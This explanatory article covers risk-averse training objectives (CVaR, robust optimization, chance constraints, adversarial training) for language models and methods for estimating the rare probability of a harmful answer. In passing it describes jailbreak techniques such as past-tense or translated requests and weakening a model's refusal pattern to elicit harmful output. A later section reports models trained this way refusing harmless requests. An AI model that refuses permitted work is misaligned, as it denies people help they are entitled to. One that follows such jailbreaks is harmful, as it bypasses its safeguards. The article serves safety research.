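The highest value is −9, which is the CVaR. Raising η slightly adds the same amount to the first term, but it also increases the average shortfall in proportion to the share of outcomes below η. Once the shortfall is divided by α, the two effects cancel when that share equals α, so the best threshold is the α-quantile. Every threshold from −2 to 3 ties here because no task has an outcome between those values. At the quantile, subtracting the divided shortfall leaves the average of the worst share.

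A developer can therefore learn the threshold η together with the model. Liu and colleagues train a small network to predict the threshold for each prompt.

### The gradient

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) shows how to change a policy to raise its CVaR. Let f(z) be the probability density of a total reward z, q the quantile, and ∇ the rate of change with respect to the policy's parameters.

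The derivation starts from the fact that the share of outcomes below q is always α. Any change in the density below q must therefore be offset by a shift in q:

∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(q) ∇q = 0

All the integrals here run over outcomes below q. CVaR is (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, and its rate of change is

(1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + q f(q) ∇q ]

By the first equation, f(q) ∇q equals −∫ ∇f(z) dz. Substituting this gives (1/α) ∫ (z − q) ∇f(z) dz. Since ∇f is f times ∇log f, the result is an average over the worst share:

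∇CVaR = E[ (Z − q) × ∇log f(Z) | Z ≤ q ]

To estimate this, the algorithm runs the policy N times, sorts the total rewards, and uses only the worst αN runs. It makes the actions in each of those runs less likely, in proportion to how far that run's total reward fell below q.

The ordinary policy gradient allows any constant in place of q, but the CVaR gradient requires q itself. If we applied the ordinary formula to the raw rewards of the worst 5% of runs, and even those rewards were positive, the update would make the worst runs more likely. Tamar and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large.

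They tested the method on Tetris, training on the worst 5% of games with 1,000 games per update. Compared with ordinary training, CVaR training lowered the average score but raised the average of the worst 5% of games. The resulting player was less likely to build deep wells, narrow gaps that can earn many points when filled but make the stack dangerously high.

### Why CVaR training can miss good strategies

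At the 5% level, a batch of 400 runs provides only 20 to learn from, and at 1% only four, so the estimates are noisy. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) proves that sampling directly from the worst share α would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its former value, which is at least a twentyfold reduction at 5%. In practice, developers can only approximate this kind of sampling.

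The agent may also find a good strategy but fail to learn from it. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A shortcut runs through a guarded zone. In 20% of runs, a guard is there and takes away an average of 32 points. A longer path has the best CVaR, even though the shortcut has the best average score.

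The agent never learned the longer path under standard CVaR training. It took that path in up to half the runs in a batch, but none of those runs were bad enough to be among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst runs. These runs all scored −32, so the quantile q was also −32 and Z − q was zero for each of them. The gradient vanished, and the policy stopped changing.

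This can happen whenever the lowest outcomes are equal and make up more than the chosen share. Suppose policy A earned −1 in 25% of cases instead of 5%. Greenberg and colleagues show that if β is the share of equal lowest outcomes, the chance of getting any useful signal in n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With β at 0.25, α at 0.05 and 400 runs per update, the chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Training would almost certainly stay stuck, even though three quarters of the runs earned the full reward.

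### Starting with every run

Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. One is to start by training on the whole batch, as usual, so the agent can learn from its successes early on. They then gradually shrink the share until it reaches the target level after 80% of training.

The other is to make dangerous conditions more common in training. After each batch, a sampler finds the conditions that led to the worst results and draws similar ones more often. In the maze, it makes the guard appear more often and charge more. To correct for the change, each run gets an importance weight equal to its original probability divided by its new one. A fifth of the runs still use the original conditions, in case different conditions become dangerous as the agent learns.

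In the maze, the agent learned the longer path only when training used both the sampler and the gradual schedule. With only the sampler, the agent still didn't learn from the successful runs. With only the schedule, it learned the shortcut, because early training rewards a good average.

The combination also did well when an agent had to drive close behind an erratic car without hitting it. At the 1% level, it lowered the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents that occurred after ordinary training. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training, even on CVaR.

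In a third test, an agent chose how many servers to run for a website with occasional surges in traffic. With ordinary training, the agent kept four servers by default, and the site was slow during surges. With standard CVaR training, it ran eight all the time. With the combined method, it kept five and added more when needed. CVaR training can therefore make an agent needlessly cautious, but better sampling can reduce this.

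The sampler works only for dangers that developers know how to vary. In the driving test, the lead car had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of 20 decisions, so it did so in about 4% of runs. The sampler could raise that chance because the researchers had made it adjustable, but it could not have produced a kind of accident that the simulation left out.

### Risk-averse training of language models

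In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used a similar gradual schedule in RLHF. They trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both old and small by current standards. The models had to continue movie reviews positively, or continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxic language. Training started on full batches and narrowed to the worst 40% of answers for reviews and the worst 20% for Wikipedia comments.

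The table compares this with ordinary RLHF. "Hardest prompts" are the ones that scored worst before the model added any text. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a fixed set of human-written texts, so lower is better.

| Task and model | Training | Average score | Score on hardest prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-J | RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| Reviews, GPT-J | Risk-averse | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |
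| Web text, GPT-2 | RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | Risk-averse | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |

The average and the tail both improved in both tasks, but perplexity rose by 4% to 5%. These figures come from one training run each. Over three runs with GPT-2, the score on the hardest prompts rose from 1.69 to 2.06 for Wikipedia comments and from 2.56 to 2.83 for web text, with small differences between runs. The gain for reviews was larger, from −1.16 to −0.44, but the runs varied so much that some of it could be due to chance.

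Risk-averse training had the better average, which is odd because ordinary RLHF optimizes for the average. This may be because the runs were short and the hardest prompts had the most room for improvement. The risk-averse models may also have moved further from their starting point, which would explain the higher perplexity. If so, ordinary RLHF with more training or a weaker drift penalty might have achieved some of the same gains.

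Training on a smaller share also reduced quality more. For GPT-2 on reviews, going from the worst 40% to the worst 20% raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

Perplexity doesn't measure all of the loss in text quality. One partial review called a movie awful and its plot stupid, then stopped at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which raised the sentiment score but makes little sense after that opening. The same classifier guided the training and graded the results, so it rewarded the contradiction in both.

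### One model with an adjustable risk level

Chaudhary and colleagues chose the worst answers from a batch with many prompts, so their method concentrates on difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues instead sampled 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the worst of those. Sampling each prompt repeatedly is better suited to failures that occur occasionally on every prompt, and the batch method to failures that occur every time on a few prompts.

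Liu and colleagues wanted one model that could work at any risk level. They added a small set of weights that change with α, so a developer could choose a low α for medical advice and a higher one for creative writing. For Pythia-70M, a very small open model, this increased the parameters by about 1% and the training time by about 8%. They trained this model at levels from 10% to 90%, and trained separate models at fixed levels with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

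For each prompt they sampled 64 answers and averaged the worst 20% and the worst 80%. The second figure is fairly close to an ordinary average. Here are the results for Pythia-70M, with higher scores better in every task:

| Task | Training | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Avoiding harm | On the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding harm | On the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
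| Avoiding toxicity | None | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Avoiding toxicity | On the worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Avoiding toxicity | On the worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Positive reviews | None | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Positive reviews | On the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Positive reviews | On the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |

For harm and toxicity, training on the worst 10% scored better in both columns, so there was no sign of a tradeoff, but there was one for reviews. Training on the worst 90% raised the near-average review score from 0.57 to 0.89, but seems to have made the worst fifth of answers more negative than before training. That would be a clear example of the average improving while the tail gets worse, although a negative movie review isn't harmful.

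But those review figures can't both be right if they describe the same answers. The score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If the worst 20% of answers average 0.29, the worst 80% can average at most 0.82, even if every other answer scores 1.

The harm scores also look suspiciously regular. Liu and colleagues repeated that test with Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than 100 times as large as Pythia-70M. Of the 20 scores for models trained at fixed levels, 18 are exactly 0.11 higher than Pythia's and the other two are 0.12 higher. Runs of the same model varied by about 0.2, so the gap between separately trained models shouldn't be this constant. The study is weak evidence until someone replicates it.

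With that caution, the adjustable model scored about as well as separate models trained for each level. At the 20% level, it scored 8.54 on harm, compared with 8.58 for a model trained at that level. A separate judge, Gemma 4 31B, rated the adjustable model's answers less harmful than the untrained model's almost every time. This suggests that the training made answers safer, but not that CVaR made them safer than ordinary RLHF would have. The harm score doesn't measure usefulness, so bland answers or refusals could score well.

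Someone still has to choose α, and Liu and colleagues note that there seems to be no generally accepted way to do it. They say people usually follow regulation or compare several values. They also warn that an adjustable level could be misused to make a model less careful, and recommend restricting the range in high-stakes uses.

### A disaster too rare to matter

Suppose policy B also has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster with a reward of −100. The disaster is 100.5 worse than B's ordinary bad outcome of 0.5, so the CVaR at 5% falls by

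0.000001 × 100.5 / 0.05 ≈ 0.002

The disaster lowers the CVaR from 0.5 to 0.498 and the mean by only about 0.0001. CVaR therefore gives the disaster about 20 times as much weight as the mean does, but the drop is still very small. In general, CVaR can multiply an outcome's weight by at most 1/α.

As a result, CVaR training can still favor a harmful change. Suppose a change to the model raises B's ordinary bad outcome from 0.5 to 0.51 but makes the disaster four times as common. The CVaR at 5% rises from 0.498 to 0.502, and the mean also rises slightly, so training on either measure would favor the change. That may be reasonable if −100 is the right value for the disaster, but not if the disaster is much worse than that.

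A smaller α would give the disaster more weight, but training would need far more data. The last column shows how many samples it takes to get 20 in the worst share.

| Worst share | B's CVaR with the disaster | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.498 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | −0.51 | 200,000 |
| One in a million | −100 | 20 million |

These needs apply to every update, because the worst share changes as the model changes. Chaudhary and colleagues used batches of 128 answers, and their whole GPT-2 training run for reviews sampled about 25,000 answers. A one-in-a-million failure would have had about a 2.5% chance of appearing at least once in that run. Their risk levels of 20% and 40% suit the fairly common bad outcomes they tested.

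Liu and colleagues' settings give about 2.6 million sampled answers, so such a failure would probably appear two or three times. But the reward model would also have to detect it. Their toxicity score runs only from −1 to 0, so training can't distinguish a catastrophe from the ordinary insults around it, and choosing a smaller α doesn't help.

The reward model's mistakes also matter more when training uses only the lowest scores. If 2% of all answers are fine but wrongly get very low scores, they could make up two fifths of the worst-scoring 5%. Much of the training would then suppress good answers.

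The opposite mistake, giving a harmful answer a good score, is more dangerous. A toxicity classifier might give a good score to a polite, clear explanation of how to poison someone. That explanation would then never be among the worst-scoring answers, and it could become more common as training makes the rude ones less likely.

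## What do worst-case objectives and limits on failure frequency add?

Worst-case objectives can protect against failures too rare to affect an average, but only if developers can name the cases in advance or find them. Limits on failure frequency stop good results on some cases from offsetting failures on others, but they don't limit how bad the remaining failures are.

The purest worst-case objective is minimax training, which scores a model by its single worst case. If L(θ, x) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on case x, the goal is

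min over θ of max over x of L(θ, x)

A worst-case objective is too strict for a language model if the cases include every answer the model could give. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so the worst possible answer is about equally terrible for every model.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is less extreme. The developer chooses a set 𝒬 of possible mixtures of cases and minimizes the average loss under the worst mixture in the set:

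min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L(θ, x)]

If 𝒬 contains only the training mixture, this is ordinary expected-value training. If 𝒬 contains every possible mixture, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst case, so the objective is minimax again.

### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR lies between those extremes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, describe it as the average under the worst reweighting of cases in which no case becomes more than 1/α times as likely. For rewards, the formula is

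CVaR(Z) = min over w of E[w × Z], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

The weight w multiplies the probability of each case, and the condition E[w] = 1 keeps the total probability at 100%.

To get the lowest average, we put as much probability as possible on the worst outcome, then on the next worst, until the total reaches 100%. Each of the office's ten tasks starts with a probability of 10%. With α at 20%, a weight can multiply that probability by at most 5, so no task can exceed 50%. The lowest average comes from giving 50% each to the losses of 16 and 2 hours, and it is −9 hours, the same CVaR as before. With α at 100%, every weight has to be 1, and the result is the mean. As α goes to zero, all the probability can go to the worst case.

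A good CVaR therefore also protects against some kinds of distribution shift. In the earlier comparison of two policies, A earned −1 and B earned 0.5 in the hardest 5% of cases. If those cases grew to 20% of use, A's average would fall from 0.90 to 0.60, while B's would fall only from 0.88 to 0.82. This protection doesn't extend to cases missing from the training distribution, because their probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 20.

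For agents that take many steps, Chow and colleagues prove a similar result in which the probabilities can change at each step. The product of these changes over the whole run can't exceed a factor of 1/α. When α is 5%, the limit is 20, so one bad event could become 20 times as likely, or two could each become about 4.5 times as likely. Allowing a factor of 20 at every step would be far more pessimistic, since the product over ten steps could reach about 10 trillion.

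### Protecting groups named in advance

Another option is to divide the training data into groups and minimize the loss of the group with the highest average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using three tasks where a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In one, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land.

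The table compares ordinary training with group-robust training that stopped early.

| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group-robust | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 97.3% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Hair color | 94.8% | 91.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 82.5% | 81.4% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

The worst group gained 12 to 47 percentage points, and the average lost one to four. Without early stopping, group-robust training helped on the bird task but barely on the other two. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce, although the networks still failed on new examples from that group.

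The method needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to suspect where the model is weak first. A developer could label past-tense requests as a group, for example, but probably only after learning that models handle them badly. The objective also averages within each group, so it can miss a one-in-a-million failure in a large group.

Recent work on language models partly avoids the need for labels. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty during training. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) groups training data by source and reports that the worst source changes as the model learns. Both methods could help with common weaknesses, but a rare danger may not show up as a difficult prompt or belong to a source of its own.

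### Training on failures that attackers find

Adversarial training needs no list of groups, because attackers search for the bad cases. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A language model continued stories, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to filter out continuations in which a character got hurt. The researchers treated each fictional injury that got through as a catastrophe.

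Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier on those passages. They then added automatic paraphrases, followed by examples that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested which words to replace. After all three rounds, the average time to find a new miss rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

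This improvement did not show up in an ordinary test. Among 100,033 random continuations, 2,447 contained injuries, and each of the four versions of the classifier missed two or three of them. Adversarial training can therefore make failures harder to find without visibly changing average performance.

The remaining misses also seemed milder, but one researcher judged this from only ten examples per classifier. Team members who used the tool themselves found more blatant misses than the contractors had.

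Later methods train the language model itself to resist attacks. Many of them solve a problem of the form

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

where x is a harmful prompt and δ is a small change to the model's internal representation of it. The maximum covers only small changes to each prompt, and the objective still averages over prompts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why models trained to resist elaborate attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense.

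Their remedy is to generate more varied prompts. They start with a harmful answer and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere, to write 1,000 prompts that might lead to it. They then train the target model on the 16 prompts that work best against it. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded under at least one of five attacks.

| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
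|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100 | 100 |
| Small changes to a fixed set of prompts | 88 | 93 |
| Best earlier method | 77 | 75 |
| Small changes to generated prompts | 36 | 18 |

The second row shows that a worst-case defense can be narrow. On Llama3-8B, four of the attacks succeeded on at most 13 requests each, but the fifth succeeded on 88. That attack writes prompts with the same diffusion technique that Hu and colleagues used to make their training data, so their method had an advantage against it. A new kind of attack might break their models as this one broke the other models.

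Adversarial training may also teach a model little more than how to begin an answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it can't correct itself after an unsafe opening. This could matter for rare failures because random sampling occasionally picks an unlikely first word.

### Limiting how many cases get worse

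A chance constraint limits the fraction of cases that fall past a threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab, whose proof showed how little a limit on average loss of safety guarantees, use one to protect models during fine-tuning. For each example in a safety dataset, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give the safe answer:

Δ = log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the safe answer, π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π is the current model. The constraint allows Δ to exceed a threshold τ on at most a share α of the examples. The threshold τ is 0.1 and α is 5%, so the safe answer can become more than about 10% less likely on at most 5% of the examples.

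Counting failures doesn't work directly in training, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and gives no gradient elsewhere. They replace it with a ramp that is never lower than the count:

max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0)

If the ramp averages at most α, the share of failures is also at most α. With a slope β of 10, the ramp simplifies to 10 × max(Δ, 0), so an example with a Δ of 1 counts ten times as much toward the limit as one at the threshold. The ramp therefore limits severity as well as frequency. By the CVaR formula, it also guarantees that Δ averages at most 0.1 over the worst 5% of examples.

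*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes a CVaR limit as the least strict convex condition that guarantees a chance constraint is met. Convexity keeps certain optimization problems easy to solve. But *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) says a CVaR limit is often too conservative in practice.

The method then corrects each training step. Let s be the step that ordinary fine-tuning would take, and let g be the average of the ramp minus α, so that g is negative while the model is within the limit. The actual step d has to satisfy

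∇g · d ≤ −κg

where κ controls how quickly the model may approach the limit. If s satisfies this, the method uses it unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that works:

d = s − λ∇g, where λ = (∇g · s + κg) / ‖∇g‖²

For example, suppose s is (2, 1) and ∇g is (1, 0), so only the first component of the step reduces safety. If the model is at the limit, g is 0, λ is 2 and the corrected step is (0, 1). If the model is below the limit, with g = −1 and κ = 1, λ is 1 and the corrected step is (1, 1).

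The guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, but training estimates them from ten safety examples at a time, which is too few to tell whether 5% of the dataset is failing. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety margin to allow for this noise. The method also takes about twice as long per step as ordinary fine-tuning.

They tested it on three models that they had first trained on safe answers. Each model then learned one of three tasks (judging movie reviews, sorting news or solving school math problems) from 1,000 examples, half of which they had replaced with harmful answers to harmful prompts. They compared the method with seven other defenses. On the two easier tasks, the method reached at least 90% accuracy with every model. The tradeoff is clearer in the math results. Each cell gives the share of 700 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, then the share of math problems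 solved.

| Training | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the math training | 35.0%, 17.0% | 54.6%, 25.0% | 78.6%, 17.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7%, 63.3% | 68.1%, 30.0% | 89.4%, 35.5% |
| SafeGrad, another defense | 49.5%, 54.2% | 61.3%, 31.7% | 82.4%, 35.8% |
| AsFT, another defense | 34.8%, 13.8% | 52.9%, 23.5% | 79.6%, 20.5% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0%, 26.7% | 54.8%, 32.5% | 79.4%, 26.8% |

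The chance constraint kept harmful answers about as common as before, and the models still learned some math. But Qwen-3.5-4B solved far fewer problems than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy figures are rough because they come from 200 problems, and that model's accuracy varied by about 11 percentage points between runs.

The constraint only keeps a model close to where it started, so Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers to most harmful prompts. And α doesn't predict the rate of harmful answers. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied α from 1% to 20% in one setting, that rate stayed between 30% and 32%. The constraint applies to the probability of stored safe answers, which is only indirectly related to what the model writes.

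The results for Qwen-3.5-9B also suggest that the tail can get worse while the failure rate barely changes. In all three tasks, the share of harmful answers stayed within about one percentage point of its starting value, but the 90th percentile of the harm scores rose from 0.781 to between 0.822 and 0.857. The evidence is weak because the scores varied between runs and don't measure severity.

### Penalizing each unsafe answer

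Rectified policy optimization, the method from Peng and colleagues that counts only positive costs, uses a similar ramp in RLHF. It maximizes

E[R(x, y)] − λ E[max(C(x, y), 0)]

minus the usual drift penalty, where R is the reward and C is the cost. In their example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5, the average of the positive parts is 2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one.

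In each training batch, every answer counts toward helpfulness, and unsafe answers also incur a penalty. The penalty weight λ rises as long as the model gives any unsafe answers, and it never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that with no limit on λ, this is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. In practice they cap λ to keep training under control, so safety is again traded off against helpfulness. A one-in-a-million catastrophe still adds almost nothing to the average of the positive costs.

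On Alpaca-7B, an older open model, the share of safe answers rose from 44% to 91% with a limit on average cost and to 96% with the rectified penalty. On a different set of prompts graded by GPT-4, the shares were 24%, 51% and 72%, respectively.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing safety on every answer makes training brittle, because training then focuses on the largest violation. Its method applies a penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit. This may be more stable, but it again lets safe answers offset unsafe ones.

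### What each limit still allows

To compare the guarantees, suppose that losses are never negative and that a developer sets each limit at 1.

| Guarantee | Largest loss possible in a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|
| The average is at most 1 | 1 million |
| The average in every named group is at most 1 | 1 million, if it is one in a million within its group |
| The worst 5% average at most 1 (CVaR) | 50,000 |
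| At most 5% of cases exceed 1 (chance constraint) | No limit |
| No case in a named set exceeds 1 (worst case) | 1 inside the set, no limit outside it |

The CVaR limit is stronger than the chance constraint, since it also ensures that at most 5% of cases exceed 1. But calculating CVaR requires a number for the severity of each failure. A chance constraint can be the better choice when nobody can estimate severity well, because it requires only a judgment of whether each case failed.

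Worst-case objectives and limits on failure frequency both depend on the dataset. A 5% limit allows 250 failures among Entesari and Fazlyab's 5,000 safety examples. Lowering the limit, α, below one in 5,000 would allow none and make it a worst-case limit on those examples, but the failure rate on other prompts could still be higher than α.

Some methods add statistical guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a model under a pessimistic cost limit, then tests the finished model. It proves that the chance of returning an unsafe model is no higher than a level the developer chooses. But it defines "unsafe" as having an average cost over the limit, so a model can pass the test and still have rare catastrophic failures.

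### Does such training make models timid?

Worst-case training often makes models refuse harmless requests, especially those that resemble dangerous ones. Hu and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals. After their training, the share of prompts that Llama3-8B answered fell from 66% to 46%, and Qwen2.5-14B's share fell from 75% to 46%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than two percentage points. Weaker training settings reduced the refusals. Even when Llama3-8B answered nearly as many prompts as the original model, it resisted the diffusion attack about as well as models trained with earlier methods.

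*CHASE* (2026) shows where such refusals can come from. It trained a model against an automated attacker that learned to disguise requests. The defended model answered over 60% of harmless factual prompts but refused over 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language, asked about the privacy of fictional characters, or involved games or stories. It seems to have learned to treat the disguises themselves as signs of harm, which would be a serious problem for a novelist.

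Separate filters can reduce a system's usefulness much less. Ziegler and colleagues' filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, yet people preferred the filtered stories 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality, because the generator could write another sentence. A person whose question is refused has no such easy substitute, but refusals can be rare. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters against jailbreaks raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations with Claude and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Few ordinary conversations resemble an attack, so this increase doesn't show how often the filters block harmless requests that do.

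Stricter safety training doesn't always make a model less helpful. In Peng and colleagues' test on Alpaca-7B, the average helpfulness score fell by 0.71 with the limit on average cost but rose by 1.01 with the rectified penalty. This may be because the rectified penalty stops pushing an answer to be safer once it counts as safe, while a limit on average cost still rewards extra caution.

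## How can the probability of a rare harmful answer be measured?

The simplest way to measure this probability is to give a model the same prompt many times and count the harmful answers. When failures are too rare for that, researchers can sample from a version of the model that fails more often, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two models. Both approaches estimate the elicitation probability, the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Estimating the chance that a random prompt leads to harm is a separate problem.

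### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives N answers to a prompt and none of them are harmful. If the true probability of a harmful answer is p and the answers are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)^N. We want the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

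p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, N clean answers give an upper bound of 3/N on p with 95% confidence, because if p were above 3/N, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come out clean. The probability that p is below 3/N may not be 95%, since it also depends on how safe we thought the model was before the test.

Showing that p is below one in a million for a single prompt therefore takes about three million answers if all of them are clean. It takes 4.7 million if one is harmful and 6.3 million if two are. Testing each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests this way would take about 940 million answers, even if every one were clean.

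Measuring p, the probability of a harmful answer, takes even more answers than ruling out a high value. With N directly sampled answers, the typical error is about 1/√(Np) as a share of p. Reducing that error to 10% requires 100/p answers, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure.

The rule of three also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only half of them, N answers without a flag give a bound of 6/N.

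### A lower limit without sampling error

When ordinary sampling finds no harmful answers, it can't show that the probability of one is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can prove the probability is at least some positive number even in that case.

All possible answers form a tree, in which each branch is a choice of next token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Suppose a path has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, and the text at that point is already harmful. That path contributes 0.0001 to the probability of harm. A second harmful path with a probability of 0.00003 raises the total to 0.00013. The true probability can't be lower than this sum, because any harmful paths the search missed would only add to it.

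The tree is too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues start with the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. They identify these branches by comparing the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) with its activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. Choosing branches poorly would make the search slower and the bound lower, but the bound would still be valid.

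In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling produced only harmless answers, which put the probability of a harmful answer between zero and 5.2%. The tree search raised the lower limit to about four in ten million. That proves the model can give a harmful answer, but the two limits still differ by a factor of more than 100,000. For Phi-4 and a similar request, the lower limit was only about two in 100 trillion.

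The search gives only a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer. A high limit can prove that a model isn't safe enough, but a low one doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful paths. Nazeri and colleagues still rely on ordinary sampling for the upper limit.

They also assume that once part of an answer is harmful, nothing that follows can make it harmless. A judge can break this rule, for example by flagging a quotation at the start of an answer but not the full answer, where the model criticizes the quotation. In three of their experiments, the judge only looked for words on a short list, which satisfies the rule automatically. But such a judge measures harm badly. For example, one list included Scapy, a Python package with many legitimate uses in networking.

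### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to the prompt, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of harm is

p = Σ P(y) h(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now take a second model, the proposal distribution, which gives answer y with probability Q(y). Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) changes nothing:

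p = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

This is an average over answers from the proposal, in which each harmful answer contributes its weight, w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), and each harmless answer contributes zero. So we can estimate it by sampling N answers from the proposal, adding up the weights of the harmful ones and dividing by N. The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the original model can.

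The ideal proposal gives only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model:

Q*(y) = P(y) h(y) / p

Every weight then equals p, so a single answer would give the correct result. But researchers can only approximate this proposal, because building it requires already knowing p.

How far a real estimate strays depends on the variance of one weighted answer, which is

Σ P(y)² h(y) / Q(y) − p²

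Q(y) is in the denominator, so the sum becomes enormous if the proposal almost never gives a harmful answer that the original model gives more often.

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt with a blunt harmful answer, a harmful answer that opens with a disclaimer, or a refusal. The true combined probability of the two harmful answers is ten in a million.

| | Blunt harmful answer | Harmful answer with disclaimer | Refusal |
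|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the original model | 1 in a million | 9 in a million | nearly 100% |
| Probability in proposal 1 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Weight with proposal 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | about 2 |
| Probability in proposal 2 | 50% | 1 in a million | about 50% |
| Weight with proposal 2 | 0.000002 | 9 | about 2 |

With proposal 1, about 500 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and each counts as 0.00002 of a harmful answer. The estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or ten in a million, which is correct. Its typical error is about 3%. If we sampled 1,000 answers directly from the original model, we would find no harmful answers 99% of the time.

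Proposal 2 also gives harmful answers half the time, but they are nearly all blunt. In 999 of 1,000 tests of this size, the answer with a disclaimer never appears, and the estimate is about one in a million, which is ten times too low. Repeating the test would usually give almost the same number, so the result would look precise. In the remaining test, one answer with a disclaimer appears with its weight of 9, and the estimate is 0.9%, which is 900 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all tests, but this doesn't help much if someone runs only one.

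To reach a typical error of 10%, proposal 1 needs 100 answers, direct sampling needs 10 million, and proposal 2 needs 81 million. A proposal that fails often can therefore need more answers than direct sampling. It will also usually make the model look safer than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making it look less safe.

### Making a model fail more often

Angell and colleagues, whose repeated tests showed that many refusals don't last, build their proposal by modifying the model they want to test. They find a pattern in its activations associated with refusing and weaken it by an adjustable amount. The modified model gives harmful answers more often but otherwise writes much like the original.

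Weakening refusals too much makes the copy's answers so unlike the original's that the weights vary wildly. Angell and colleagues use two methods to keep the sampled answers closer to the original's. The first mixes the two models' token probabilities at each step. The second has the unsafe copy write only the first few tokens and the original finish the answer. Because the original writes everything after the switch, only the opening tokens affect the weight.

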